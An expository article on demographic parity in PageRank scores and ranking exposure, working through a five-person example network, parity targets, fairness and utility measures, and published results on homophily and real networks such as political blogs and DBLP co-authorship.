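# Demographic parity in the sharing of ranking scores and exposure among groups

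## Scores, rankings and groups: what the reader needs first

Some algorithms divide a fixed total among recipients. PageRank, the method Google first used to order web pages, divides one unit of score among the members of a network. A ranked list of job candidates or search results divides its readers' attention among its entries. The recipients often belong to groups, such as women and men or left-leaning and right-leaning blogs, and a group's share is the sum of what its members receive. Demographic parity is a rule that ties each group's share to its size. Researchers adapted it from yes-or-no decisions such as admissions and loans, where it works a little differently.

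The sensitive attribute is the characteristic that sorts recipients into groups, commonly gender, race or political leaning. Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich (2022), in *Fairness in Ranking*, treat such attributes as categories with two or more values, and use "protected group" for a minority or a historically disadvantaged group. They think fairness applies mainly to data about people. Work on PageRank is less strict about limiting it to people. Tsioutsiouliklis, Pitoura and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness-Aware PageRank*, apply the same arithmetic to researchers grouped by gender and to books about US politics grouped by leaning. They colour the protected group red and the rest blue.

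### PageRank as a walk with restarts

Gleich recounts in *PageRank beyond the Web* (2014) that Google's engineers needed a way to identify the important pages when a query matched an immense number of pages with nearly the same words. Their solution uses an imaginary surfer who usually clicks a random link on the current page but occasionally jumps to a page chosen without regard to the current one. A page's score is the fraction of time the surfer spends there in the long run. A link therefore works as an endorsement, and it is worth more when it comes from a page that the surfer visits often or one that has few other links.

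Nothing in this depends on web pages. The walk runs on any network of nodes joined by links, and Gleich finds it in bibliometrics, biology, sports and the analysis of road networks. Kariotakis and Konar (2026), in *FairRARI*, add link prediction, community detection and machine learning on graphs. For a network of n nodes the scores are the solution of

p = (1 − γ)Pᵀp + γv

with these symbols:

- p is the list of n scores, one for each node.
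- γ is the restart probability, the chance that the walker jumps at a given step instead of following a link. The usual value is 0.15.
- v is the restart vector, a list of n probabilities from which the walker draws where to land after a jump. Usually every node has the same chance, 1/n.
- P is the transition matrix, a table whose entry P[i,j] is the probability of going from node i to node j when the walker follows a link. If node i links to four others, each of the four has 1/4 in row i and everyone else has 0.

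The raised T means that rows and columns change places. Its effect is that Pᵀp lists what arrives at each node: for node j, the sum over all i of p(i) times P[i,j]. A node with no outgoing links would strand the walker, so Tsioutsiouliklis and colleagues let the walker jump from there to any node with equal chance. (Notation varies. Gleich writes α for 1 − γ and swaps the rows and columns of P from the start, which makes the T unnecessary. The scores are the same.)

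The scores add up to 1 because the walker is always at some node. This also follows from the equation. Each row of P sums to 1, so following links moves score around without changing the total, and v also sums to 1. If s is the sum of all the scores, the equation gives s = (1 − γ)s + γ, and the only solution is s = 1.

Suppose a social network has five people, three of them blue (Ana, Ben, Cem) and two red (Dora, Eli). Ana follows Ben, Ben follows Ana and Cem, Cem follows Ana and Dora, Dora follows Ana and Eli, and Eli follows only Dora. We compute the scores by starting everyone at 0.2, putting these values into the right-hand side of the equation, and feeding the result back in.

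In the first step, Ana receives half of Ben's, Cem's and Dora's scores of 0.2 each, for a total of 0.3. Multiplying this by 0.85 and adding her share of the restarts (0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03) gives her a new score of 0.285. The same calculation gives the others' new scores.

| | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (blue) | 0.200 | 0.285 | 0.285 | 0.270 | 0.287 |
| Ben (blue) | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.272 | 0.272 | 0.274 |
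| Cem (blue) | 0.200 | 0.115 | 0.115 | 0.146 | 0.146 |
| Dora (red) | 0.200 | 0.285 | 0.177 | 0.207 | 0.184 |
| Eli (red) | 0.200 | 0.115 | 0.151 | 0.105 | 0.108 |
| Red total | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.328 | 0.312 | 0.293 |

(Each figure is rounded separately, so some columns are off by 0.001.)

The last row is the red group's score mass, the sum of its members' scores. It does not change in the first step, and then it falls. Only two links cross between the groups, Cem's to Dora and Dora's to Ana, and each carries half the score of the member it starts from. Cem and Dora start with equal scores, so the red group gains as much as it loses. After one step Dora has 0.285 and Cem 0.115, and from then on Dora's link takes more out of the red group than Cem's brings in. The restarts, which land on a red member two times in five, keep the red total from falling further.

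After three steps the scores are close to their final values, but Ben is still wrongly ahead of Ana. Gleich proves that after k steps from v, the errors summed over all nodes are at most 2(1 − γ)ᵏ. With γ = 0.15, this bound is below one in a million after a hundred steps. The restarts also guarantee that the equation has exactly one solution.

### The network from one member's position

The restart vector need not be uniform. If it puts all its probability on one node, every restart returns the walker there, and the resulting scores are called personalised PageRank for that node. A walker who keeps returning to Eli tends to stay near Eli, so how often the walker visits each other person measures how close that person is to Eli. Tsioutsiouliklis and colleagues note that recommender systems use these values as a measure of proximity. According to Gleich, most applications of PageRank use either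 this local form or the global one, in which restarts are spread nearly evenly across the nodes.

In the five-person network, the two red members together receive 0.13 when the walk restarts at Ana, 0.16 when it restarts at Ben, 0.24 at Cem, 0.42 at Dora and 0.51 at Eli. The figures for Dora and Eli include 0.15 from the restarts themselves, which always land on a red member. The five figures average 0.293, which matches the red total in the table because ordinary PageRank is always the average of the personalised versions, weighted by the restart vector.

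### From scores to places

Sorting the scores from highest to lowest gives the ranking, which here is Ana, Ben, Dora, Cem, Eli. The ranking doesn't show the size of the gaps between scores. Ana is ahead of Ben by 0.013 and Ben is ahead of Dora by 0.090, but both gaps become a difference of one place.

One place in a ranking can matter a great deal to the person in it. Zehlike and colleagues use the example of an invented university that scores eight applicants by adding up a school grade and two test marks, and interviews the top four in order. The totals are 14, 12, 11, 10, 8, 7, 6 and 4. The gap between fourth and fifth is two points, the same as between first and second, but it separates an applicant who gets an interview from one who doesn't. Half of the applicants are women, but only one of the four interviews goes to a woman.

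Even without a cut-off, people look more closely at the top of a list than at the bottom. An entry's exposure is the attention it can expect from its position. *Inequality and inequity in network-based ranking and recommendation algorithms* (Espín-Noboa, Wagner and colleagues, 2022) notes that such algorithms now help people choose whom to follow, cite and hire. It also cites earlier findings that follow recommendations make popular users more popular still, and that nodes high in a PageRank ranking tend to stay there. If the social network above suggested two accounts to every newcomer, it would suggest Ana and Ben, and their lead would grow.

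### Homophily

Because scores travel along links, they depend on who links to whom. People link disproportionately to people like themselves, which sociologists call homophily. *Birds of a Feather*, a 2001 review of the evidence by McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Cook, gives a 1954 study of friendship by Lazarsfeld and Merton as the classic citation for the term. The review found the strongest divides by race and ethnicity, followed roughly in order by age, religion, education, occupation and gender. In one national US sample from the 1980s, 8% of adults with at least two confidants named one of another race. Random choice would have produced more than seven times as much mixing.

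Group sizes alone produce some of the pattern, so it has to be compared with random choice. In a population that is 90% blue, blue people will mostly know other blue people even if everyone picks acquaintances at random. McPherson and colleagues call the part expected by chance baseline homophily and the excess inbreeding homophily.

Tsioutsiouliklis and colleagues measure homophily by dividing the fraction of each group's links that cross to the other group by the fraction expected. A value near 1 means no homophily, and a value well below 1 means strong homophily. In a network of 92 political books, linked when the same customers bought them, the values are about 0.06 for both political sides, so very few links cross between them. Homophily by gender is weak in a network of about 13,000 computer scientists linked by co-authorship, where the values are 0.96 for women and 0.86 for men, with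 genders guessed by a software package.

The five-person network lies in between. One in five links from blue members goes to a red member. If blue members chose at random among the other four people, half of their links would go to red members, so the ratio is 0.4. For red members, the ratio is 0.44.

In *Homophily influences ranking of minorities in social networks*, Karimi, Génois and colleagues (2018) used a model to show that a minority's position in a ranking by number of links depends on both its relative size and the presence of homophily. PageRank uses links less directly, so its behaviour needs to be examined separately.

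### Parity in yes-or-no decisions

One formal answer to how much a group should receive comes from research on classification, where an algorithm sorts people into those who get something and those who do not. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) had university admissions and online advertising in mind when they wrote *Fairness Through Awareness*. Their main example, taken from a newspaper report, was a tracking network that sorted website visitors into 66 market segments, which a bank used to decide which credit card to show each visitor.

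They define statistical parity, another name for demographic parity, as the property that the people who receive a positive (or a negative) decision have the same demographics as the population as a whole. The more common formula compares rates:

Pr(yes | red) = Pr(yes | blue)

The vertical bar means "given that the person is". *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) lists other names for the same condition, including independence, equal acceptance rate, benchmarking and group fairness.

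The two versions, equal success rates and proportional shares of the positive decisions, are equivalent, as *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) sets out. Suppose 40 red and 60 blue applicants compete for 20 places. With equal rates, a fifth of each group gets in, so 8 red and 12 blue applicants succeed. The red group then has 40% of the places, which matches its share of the applicants. The same holds for any success rate q above zero, because the red group receives 40q of the 100q positive decisions.

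Dwork and colleagues also define approximate parity, which holds "up to bias ε" if the distributions of outcomes in the two groups differ by at most ε. With only two possible outcomes, that difference is the gap between the acceptance rates, so a college that admits 22% of one group and 20% of the other satisfies parity up to 0.02.

### When the total is fixed

It is not obvious how to apply this to a ranking. *Measuring Fairness in Ranked Outputs* (2016), an early attempt, had to begin with the question of what counts as a positive outcome in a ranked list, since everyone on the list has a place. PageRank raises the same difficulty because, with uniform restarts, every node gets at least γ/n, which is 0.03 in the five-person network. The fraction of each group that receives some score is therefore always 100%, so every network satisfies a rule requiring equal rates. A cutoff, such as the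 top ten, restores a yes-or-no outcome but ignores all differences among those above it and among those below it. The other option is a constraint on shares, which compares amounts instead of rates.

Amounts from a fixed total behave differently from loan approvals. Suppose a bank approves 30 of 60 blue applicants and 10 of 40 red ones, rates of 50% and 25%. It can reach parity by approving ten more red applicants, and no blue applicant loses a loan. The bank may lose money on it, but the cost does not fall on the other group. (Admissions with a set number of places are less forgiving: there an extra yes for one applicant means a no for another.)

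The PageRank totals of the two groups always sum to 1, so one can rise only if the other falls. Tsioutsiouliklis and colleagues write this as PR(B) = 1 − PR(R), where R is the red group and B is the blue group. Dora and Eli together have 0.293, so raising their total to 0.4 requires taking 0.107 from Ana, Ben and Cem, about 15% of what those three have now. The group totals alone do not determine which of the three loses the most.

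## How the parity constraint on shares is defined

Giving Dora and Eli a total of 0.4 is one case of a more general rule. Tsioutsiouliklis and colleagues allow the target to be any number φ between 0 and 1. They call a PageRank algorithm φ-fair on a network if

PR(R) = φ

which means that the scores of the red members add up to φ and those of the blue members to 1 − φ.

Only the groups' total scores matter, not how the score reached the red group or how it is divided among the members. The property depends on both the algorithm and the network. Ordinary PageRank gives the red members 0.293 in the five-person network, so it is 0.293-fair there, but that value would change if Eli started following Ana.

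*Graph Neural Network Surrogates of Fair Graph Filtering* (Krasanakis and Papadopoulos, 2023) covers a wider family of methods that spread scores along links, including some whose scores do not add up to 1. For these, the red group's total score must equal φ times the total of all scores.

### More than two groups

Kariotakis and Konar extend the rule to K groups, where each node belongs to exactly one group. Group k, written S_k, has its own target φ_k, and the constraint is

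Σ p(i) over all i in S_k = φ_k, for k = 1, …, K

Scores may not be negative. The targets must add up to 1, so choosing all but one target determines the last. Kariotakis and Konar call this constraint φ-sum-fairness to distinguish it from a rule about an individual's minimum score, which a later section covers.

The network of 92 political books described earlier leaves out 13 that are neither left-leaning nor right-leaning. The full network has 105 books, of which 43 are left-leaning, 13 are neutral and 49 are right-leaning. Wang, Zhou and Gionis (2026), in *Fairness-aware PageRank via Edge Reweighting*, report that ordinary PageRank gives these groups shares of 0.42, 0.10 and 0.48. Targets proportional to group size would be 0.41, 0.12 and 0.47.

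### The parity target

Demographic parity is the version with those proportional targets. If group k has n_k of the n members, then

φ_k = n_k/n

This is the same as requiring every group to have the mean score 1/n. The proof takes two lines:

- If group k has the total n_k/n, its mean is (n_k/n) ÷ n_k = 1/n.
- If group k has the mean 1/n, its total is n_k × (1/n) = n_k/n.

Take ten people, three of them red. Parity gives the red group 0.3 and the blue group 0.7, and the mean is 0.1 in both. The red scores could be 0.20, 0.06 and 0.04, and the blue ones 0.25, 0.15, 0.10, 0.08, 0.06, 0.04 and 0.02. Individuals differ by a factor of more than ten, but parity holds. If the red total were only 0.24, the red mean would be 0.08 and the blue mean about 0.109. (In ranked lists, the corresponding condition is equal mean exposure.)

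Equal means also let us compare groups by their rates of positive outcomes, as we do for yes-or-no decisions. That comparison seemed useless for PageRank because everyone receives some score. Krasanakis and Papadopoulos make it possible by treating a score as proportional to the probability of a positive outcome. Suppose a website promotes one of the ten accounts each day, picked at random with probabilities equal to the scores. The average chance of promotion among a group's members is then the group's mean score. Under parity, that average is 10% a day for both red and blue accounts, so the two groups have equal success rates in the sense of Dwork and colleagues.

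### Other targets in the same formula

The definition of φ-fairness does not include group size. In *Pagerank Fairness in Networks*, Pitoura gives φ = 0.5 as an example of a policy that treats the two groups as equally important, however many members they have. She also lists demographic parity as a possible setting. The two policies are the same only when the groups are of equal size.

A different target comes from the "four-fifths rule" for hiring and promotion in the US Code of Federal Regulations (2024). If the selection rate for one race, sex or ethnic group is less than 80% of the highest group's rate, federal agencies generally treat the gap as evidence of adverse impact. Raghavan and Kim (2026), in *Limitations of Four Fifths Rule*, give the example of a benefit that goes to 67% of Black applicants and 90% of white applicants. The ratio is 67/90, or 74%, which is below the 80% threshold.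 They note that many computer scientists use the rule to check whether a model complies with anti-discrimination law.

Tsioutsiouliklis and colleagues suggest that φ could follow this rule, and Krasanakis and Papadopoulos supply the conversion. They replace selection rates with mean scores. If the red mean is to be ρ times the blue mean, and the groups have n_R and n_B members, then

φ = ρn_R / (ρn_R + n_B)

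For three red and seven blue people and ρ = 0.8, the lowest red total that passes is 2.4/9.4, or about 0.255. The blue mean must also be at least 80% of the red mean, which caps the red total at about 0.349. The four-fifths rule therefore permits a range of totals around parity, while φ-fairness requires a single value.

The conversion borrows a number from the law, but meeting the resulting target is not legal compliance, because the regulation covers the selection of people, not their scores. The number may not stay in force, since a proposal to rescind the decades-old federal guidelines has gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

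A target can also be set above a group's share of the population to boost that group. In the co-authorship network of computer scientists, women make up 17% of the authors and receive 16% of the score under ordinary PageRank. Tsioutsiouliklis and colleagues set φ = 0.3 there to represent women better. With this target, the average woman has about twice the score of the average man.

Here is what these policies would mean for the ten people, with a boost to 0.4 as the last example:

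| Policy | Red total (φ) | Red mean | Blue mean | Red mean ÷ blue mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 1.00 |
| Four-fifths minimum | 0.255 | 0.085 | 0.106 | 0.80 |
| Equal halves | 0.500 | 0.167 | 0.071 | 2.33 |
| Deliberate boost | 0.400 | 0.133 | 0.086 | 1.56 |

All four scorings are φ-fair, each for its own φ, but only one satisfies demographic parity. A scoring that left the red group with 5% would also be φ-fair, for φ = 0.05. Readers therefore learn little from the word "fair" unless they know the target, which can change within one paper. Tsioutsiouliklis and colleagues use parity when they ask whether ordinary PageRank is fair, 0.5 when they draw their networks, and 0.3 when they list the top authors. Kariotakis and Konar illustrate their method on the political books with a target of 0.9 for a group that has just under half of the books. This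 target is a stress test of the algorithm, and nobody proposes it as a policy.

Wang and colleagues say that targets proportional to group size are a common choice, but that others may suit a particular application better. Their algorithm takes the targets as given. Whether group size is the right basis is discussed near the end.

### Parity inside a chosen subset

Sometimes only part of a network matters. Someone choosing speakers for a database conference may care how the score is divided among database researchers, and not about the other authors in the network. For such cases Tsioutsiouliklis and colleagues define targeted fairness. Let S be the chosen subset and S_R its red members. The rule is

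PR(S_R) = φ × PR(S)

The red members of the subset must hold a fraction φ of the subset's total. Parity within the subset requires φ to equal the fraction of its members that are red.

Parity in the whole network doesn't guarantee this. Suppose four of the ten people above attended a conference: two red members with scores of 0.06 and 0.04, and two blue members with scores of 0.25 and 0.15. Half of the attendees are red, but they have only a fifth of the attendees' combined score (0.10 of 0.50). The red total in the whole network is still 0.3 because the third red member, who didn't attend, has a score of 0.20.

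Targeted parity would give the red pair 0.25 if the four kept their combined 0.50. It would also hold if the four had a combined 0.30 and the red pair had 0.15. The rule does not fix the subset's total, so a correction could in principle lower the scores of everyone it was meant to cover.

Tsioutsiouliklis and colleagues tried targeted fairness with φ = 0.3 on two subsets: researchers who had published at SIGIR (information retrieval) and those who had published at SIGMOD (databases). With one of their algorithms, the highest-scoring woman was Susan Dumais for the SIGIR subset and Jennifer Widom for the SIGMOD subset. They describe both women as authorities in their fields. This anecdotal evidence suggests that the choice of subset affects who benefits as well as how much the group receives.

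### Why the constraint is easy to work with

For the five-person network, parity comes down to one equation:

p(Dora) + p(Eli) = 0.4

The parity constraint is linear because it only adds scores and never multiplies them together. The version for K groups is a set of K such equations. Targeted fairness is also linear, since φ is a fixed number and both sides of its equation are sums of scores multiplied by constants.

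As a result, the permitted lists of scores form a convex set, meaning that any mixture of two permitted lists is also permitted. Suppose one list gives Dora and Eli 0.20 each and another gives them 0.35 and 0.05. The list halfway between them gives Dora 0.275 and Eli 0.125, which still add up to 0.4. In general, if two lists both give a group the total φ_k, a mixture with weights t and 1 − t gives it tφ_k + (1 − t)φ_k = φ_k. Mixing can't produce a negative score either.

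For some other rules about groups, the average of two lists that satisfy the rule can break it. Suppose a red member must have the highest score. One list that satisfies this rule gives Dora 0.40, Ana 0.35, Ben 0.10, Cem 0.10 and Eli 0.05. Swapping Dora's and Eli's scores gives another, since both are red. Averaging the two lists gives Dora and Eli 0.225 each, while Ana, who is not red, has the highest score at 0.35, so the average breaks the rule.

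Convexity matters for finding the best permitted list. If the measure of departure from the original scores is also convex, as squared distance is, then a list that no small change can improve is the best one overall, so a program that makes repeated small improvements will not get stuck at a worse one. Tsioutsiouliklis and colleagues use this to solve one version of their problem with a standard solver, and Kariotakis and Konar use it to show that their constrained problem has exactly one solution.

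The advantage depends on what the program can adjust. Wang and colleagues leave the restarts unchanged and adjust the weights of existing links, which are the entries of the transition matrix. The group totals are linear in the scores, but the scores are not linear in the link weights, since a change to one link also affects everyone further along the walk. They prove that the distance from the targets is not a convex function of the transition matrix. Their method therefore guarantees only a local optimum, which small changes cannot improve but a quite different setting might.

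The constraint also leaves most of the decision open. For ten people in two groups, there are ten scores and two equations, so eight of the scores can vary independently as long as no score is negative.

### Measuring how far a scoring is from its targets

When a method only gets close to its targets, the size of the miss needs a number. Wang and colleagues use the mean squared gap between group totals and targets, which they call the fairness loss:

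L = (1/K) × Σ (total of group k − φ_k)², summed over the K groups

In the five-person network, the red group is 0.107 below parity and the blue group is 0.107 above it. The loss is the average of the two squared gaps, about 0.011. With two groups, the gaps are always the same size, so the square root of the loss equals that size. For the three groups of political books, the gaps from parity are about 0.01, 0.02 and 0.01, and the loss is roughly 0.0003.

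The neutral books are almost a fifth short of their target, even though that last figure looks negligible. The fairness loss measures gaps in absolute terms, so a large shortfall for a small group can look minor. A group with 6% of the members and 1% of the score has a loss of 0.0025, the same as a group with 50% of the members and 45% of the score.

The ratio of mean scores distinguishes the two cases. It is about 0.16 for the small group and 0.82 for the large one, and only the large group's ratio would pass the four-fifths rule. Krasanakis and Papadopoulos measure parity with this ratio, dividing the smaller mean by the larger so that 1 is perfect parity. They prefer it to a difference because it stays the same when all scores are multiplied by a constant. For example, rates of 0.8 and 0.6 differ by 0.2, and rates of 0.4 and 0.3 differ by 0.1, but the ratio is 0.75 for both pairs. In the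 five-person network, the ratio is 0.62.

### Measuring what the correction costs

The other quantity of interest is utility loss, the distance between the constrained scores and the original ones. Calling this distance a loss assumes that the original PageRank scores are worth preserving, as Tsioutsiouliklis and colleagues state openly. Someone who thinks unequal treatment distorted the original scores could accept every number below and deny that it measures a loss.

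Several measures are in use, and they can give different results. The table applies them to two invented corrections of the five-person network, both of which reach parity. The "spread" correction takes part of the 0.107 from every blue member and divides the total between the two red members. The "single transfer" moves the whole 0.107 from Ana to Dora.

| | Original | Spread | Single transfer |
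|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (blue) | 0.287 | 0.250 | 0.180 |
| Ben (blue) | 0.274 | 0.220 | 0.274 |
| Cem (blue) | 0.146 | 0.130 | 0.146 |
| Dora (red) | 0.184 | 0.230 | 0.292 |
| Eli (red) | 0.108 | 0.170 | 0.108 |
| Red total | 0.293 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| Squared distance | | 0.010 | 0.023 |
| Total variation distance | | 0.107 | 0.107 |
| Kendall's tau | | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Mean relative change | | 0.25 | 0.19 |

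Squared distance, which Tsioutsiouliklis and colleagues use, is the sum of the squares of the individual changes. One large change therefore adds more to the distance than several small ones with the same total, so the distance for the single transfer is more than twice as large.

Kariotakis and Konar mainly use total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes. This is the fraction of the total score that moves between members. It is at least the gap the correction has to close, here 0.107, and it equals that gap whenever no red member loses score and no blue member gains any. Both corrections meet this condition, so the distance is 0.107 for both and does not distinguish them.

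Kendall's tau compares the two rankings pair by pair and ignores the sizes of the scores. It is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in reversed order, divided by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings give 1 and opposite rankings give −1. The spread correction puts Dora ahead of Ben and Eli ahead of Cem, which reverses two of the ten pairs among the five people, so tau is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. The single transfer reverses three pairs, which gives 0.4. A swap at the bottom of the list counts as much as one at the top. Kariotakis and Konar also compare the top places separately.

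Wang and colleagues use Spearman's coefficient, another measure of agreement between rankings, computed within each group and averaged by group size. The average ignores changes of order between red and blue members, which a correction between groups may well have to make. The spread correction keeps the order within both groups and scores a perfect 1. The single transfer drops Ana below Ben and scores 0.7.

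The spread correction does worse than the single transfer only in the last row of the table, which measures relative change. Krasanakis and Papadopoulos object that absolute changes largely hide what happens to people with low scores, who often belong to the protected group. They divide each change by the person's original score and average over everyone. Eli's gain of 0.062 is more than half of Eli's original score, and it raises the average for the spread correction to 0.25. The single transfer leaves three people's scores unchanged and averages 0.19.

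## When ordinary PageRank meets parity and when it does not

How much a correction must change the scores depends on how far ordinary PageRank is from parity. The easiest case to work out is an undirected network, where every link runs both ways, with a walker that never restarts.

### Counting link ends

Suppose a network has m links and node i has d(i) of them, called its degree. Every link has two ends, so the degrees add up to 2m. If each node i starts with the score d(i)/2m and divides it equally among its links, it sends 1/2m along each one. Node j has d(j) links, so it receives d(j)/2m, which is the score it started with. The scores therefore stay the same, and in a connected network they are the only scores adding up to 1 that do.

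A group's share is then its share of all link ends. If D_k is the sum of the degrees in group k, parity requires

D_k/2m = n_k/n, or equivalently D_k/n_k = 2m/n

The left side of the second equation is the group's average degree, and the right side is the average degree in the whole network. So parity holds exactly when all groups have the same average degree.

If we ignore the direction of the follows in the five-person network, there are six links and twelve link ends. Ana, Cem and Dora have three ends each, Ben has two and Eli has one. The red members have 4 of the 12 ends, which gives them 0.333 of the score instead of the 0.4 required for parity. Their average degree is 2, compared with 2.67 for the blue members.

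Restarts change this a little. With γ = 0.15 and uniform restarts, the red total in the undirected version is 0.354. Grolmusz (2012) proved in *A Note on the PageRank of Undirected Graphs* that, with uniform restarts, PageRank in an undirected network is exactly proportional to degree only if all nodes have the same degree, although papers often state the proportionality without this condition. He also bounded the error, measured as the sum over all nodes of the absolute difference between PageRank score and share of link ends. The error is at most the sum of the absolute differences between each node's share of link ends and 1/n, and at least γ/(2 − γ) times that sum, which is about 8% of it for γ = 0.15. In the example, the error is 0.04 and the other sum is 0.30.

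Avrachenkov, Kadavankandy and colleagues (2015) showed in *PageRank in Undirected Random Graphs* that PageRank is approximately a mixture of the restart distribution and the degree distribution in large random networks where a walker spreads out quickly. Uniform restarts pull this mixture towards parity, because on their own they would give each group a share of the score equal to its share of the population. The approximation needs a further correction in networks with communities, because a walker who lands in a community tends to stay there for a while.

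### Score that crosses between groups

Links in many networks have a direction, and then counting link ends is not enough. It helps to look only at the score that passes between the groups. Let s be the red group's share of the score and r its share of the nodes. At each step, links carry some score from red nodes to blue ones ("out") and some from blue nodes to red ones ("in"). If every node has at least one outgoing link and restarts are uniform, the PageRank equation summed over the red nodes is

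s = (1 − γ)(s + in − out) + γr

and rearranging it gives

s − r = ((1 − γ)/γ) × (in − out)

Parity therefore holds exactly when equal amounts of score cross in the two directions. With γ = 0.15, the gap from parity is 5.67 times the difference between the two amounts. In the original five-person network, Cem's link brings in 0.073 and Dora's takes out 0.092. The difference is 0.019, so the gap is 0.107.

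If no links cross between the groups, both flows are zero and each group's share of PageRank equals its share of the population, even if one group has ten times as many links per member as the other. Complete segregation therefore satisfies demographic parity, which is odd for a fairness criterion.

### Homophily and group size in simulated networks

Tsioutsiouliklis and colleagues grew artificial networks to see how homophily and group size affect the shares. Their model starts from a small connected network and adds one node at a time. Each new node is red with probability r. The model picks an existing node as a possible link, with probability proportional to that node's degree, so well-connected nodes tend to gain more links. The link forms with probability α if the two nodes have the same colour and 1 − α if they don't. If no link forms, the model tries again until one does. Values of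 α above 0.5 produce homophily, and values below 0.5 produce heterophily, a preference for the other group.

In the symmetric case, both groups have the same α. With homophily (α of 0.7 or 0.9), the nodes formed two clusters with few links between them, and ordinary PageRank came close to parity, with the minority very slightly below it. With heterophily (α of 0.1 or 0.3), the majority fell below parity because many new blue nodes tended to link to red nodes, and those links were shared among few red nodes. The smaller the minority, the further the majority fell below parity.

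In the asymmetric case, the blue group is neutral, with α fixed at 0.5, and only the red group's α varies. When the red group was homophilic, it kept its score while still receiving links from blue nodes, so the blue group lost. When the red group was heterophilic, it passed score to blue nodes, which had no matching preference for red nodes, so the red group lost. Group size did not change which group lost, but the gaps were larger when the red group was larger.

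Counting link ends reproduces most of this. Let x be the red group's share of link ends once the network has grown for a long time. Each newcomer adds two ends, one for itself and one for the node it links to, so

2x = r + rA + (1 − r)B

Here A is the chance that a red newcomer links to a red node, and B is the same chance for a blue newcomer. In the symmetric case A = αx/(αx + (1 − α)(1 − x)), and B is the same expression with α and 1 − α exchanged. If the blue group is neutral, B = x. Solving for x with a red minority of 20% gives these shares:

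| Red group's α | Both groups have this α | Blue group is neutral |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.17 |
| 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 | 0.17 | 0.30 |

These shares are for a walker without restarts. In the symmetric case (middle column), strong heterophily more than doubles the minority's share, while homophily lowers it by only a few points. The loss is slightly smaller at 0.9 than at 0.7. Borgs, Henning and colleagues (2026), in *Power-law hypothesis and (un)fairness of PageRank on undirected multi-type PAMs*, study the same kind of growth, in which each newcomer may bring several links. They show that x is approximately r − (½ − r)(1 − α) when α is close to 1, so the minority's loss shrinks to zero as the groups separate.

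Borgs and colleagues also examine PageRank itself, in the case where restarts are so frequent that the walker seldom follows a link. The minority's share is then roughly

r + (1 − γ)(h − r)

where h is the fraction of a node's neighbours who belong to the minority, averaged over all nodes. They find that this share is below the minority's size under homophily and above it under heterophily, in agreement with the simulations. With the usual γ of 0.15 the walker follows links most of the time, so the formula may be a poor guide to the size of the gap.

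### Four real networks

Most work on fair PageRank uses some version of the same few real networks. Two of them, the political books and the computer scientists linked by co-authorship, were mentioned earlier. The table lists the co-authorship network as DBLP, after the bibliography that supplied the data. The political blogs network consists of US blogs joined by hyperlinks. In the retweet network, the nodes are Twitter users and the links are retweets of political posts.

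Tsioutsiouliklis and colleagues report the sizes, crossing ratios and scores in the table below. The crossing ratio, the measure of homophily described earlier, is the rate of links to the other group relative to chance.

| Network | Nodes | Red group | Share of nodes | Crossing ratio, red | Crossing ratio, blue | Estimated share of score | Actual share of score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
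| Books | 92 | Left-leaning | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Blogs | 1,222 | Left-leaning | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| DBLP | 13,015 | Women | 0.17 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Retweets | 18,470 | Left-leaning | 0.61 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The estimates come from the equation for score that crosses between groups. If c_R is the fraction of red nodes' links that go to blue nodes, c_B is the fraction of blue nodes' links that go to red ones, and every node crosses at its group's average rate, then

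s = (γr + (1 − γ)c_B) / (γ + (1 − γ)(c_R + c_B))

For the blogs, c_R is about 0.28 × 0.52, or 15%, and c_B is about 0.04 × 0.48, or 2%. The estimate ignores which individual blogs do the linking, but it is off by only 0.03 for the blogs and by 0.01 or less for the other networks.

Two different situations lead to near-parity. In the book network, hardly any links cross the political divide, and each side keeps the score that its restarts bring in. The network is still very one-sided when seen from any single book, as a later section discusses. In the co-author network, links between women and men are almost as common as chance would predict, and the flows of score between the two groups nearly balance. But near-parity in total score does not put women near the top of that ranking.

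The blogs are far from parity because left-leaning blogs linked to the other side much more often than it linked to them. Tsioutsiouliklis and colleagues give the same explanation, though they call the right-leaning group only "slightly more homophilic", which seems an understatement for a ratio of 0.04 against 0.28. The retweet network has a similar but smaller imbalance, and its left-leaning majority ends up four points short of parity.

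### How common large gaps are

Kariotakis and Konar report each group's share of the ordinary PageRank score for 22 data sets, many more than earlier papers did. In 21 of them, every group's share of the score is within 0.02 of its share of the nodes. The exception is the political blogs data set, where one group has 0.48 of the nodes but 0.25 of the score.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because many of the 22 overlap. Twelve are six networks of Twitch streamers, each for a different language or region, counted twice. Each appears once with two groups, based on whether the streamer uses mature language, and once with four, split further by whether the streamer is a Twitch partner. A thirteenth is another Twitch network, and two more are the same co-author network with different groupings. That leaves 15 distinct networks, seven of them from Twitch.

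Only six of the 15 networks have groups based on gender or political leaning. Among the others, GitHub developers are divided into web and machine-learning specialists. The Slashdot groups come from a partitioning program, METIS, rather than a sensitive attribute. METIS splits a network into parts with few links between them, so one would expect a result near parity.

Whether links are directed may also affect parity. The one large gap occurs in one of the two directed networks. The other 13 networks are undirected, so every link that takes score out of a group also brings some in. Kariotakis and Konar treat the retweets as undirected and report a share of 0.61 for left-leaning users, which is parity, whereas the 2021 paper reported 0.57.

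A gap of two percentage points can be large for a small group. In the English-language Twitch network, one of the four groups has 187 of the 7,126 members, or 2.6%, and a rounded score share of 0.02. The unrounded share is between 0.015 and 0.025, so the group's average member has between 57% and 95% of the network's average score.

### Three figures for the same blogs

The blogs are the most useful test of a parity correction because they have a large gap to close, but three papers report different sizes for that gap.

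| Paper | Blogs | Links | Left-leaning share of score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsioutsiouliklis and colleagues | 1,222 | 19,089 | 0.33 |
| Wang and colleagues | 1,224 | 19,025 | 0.48 |
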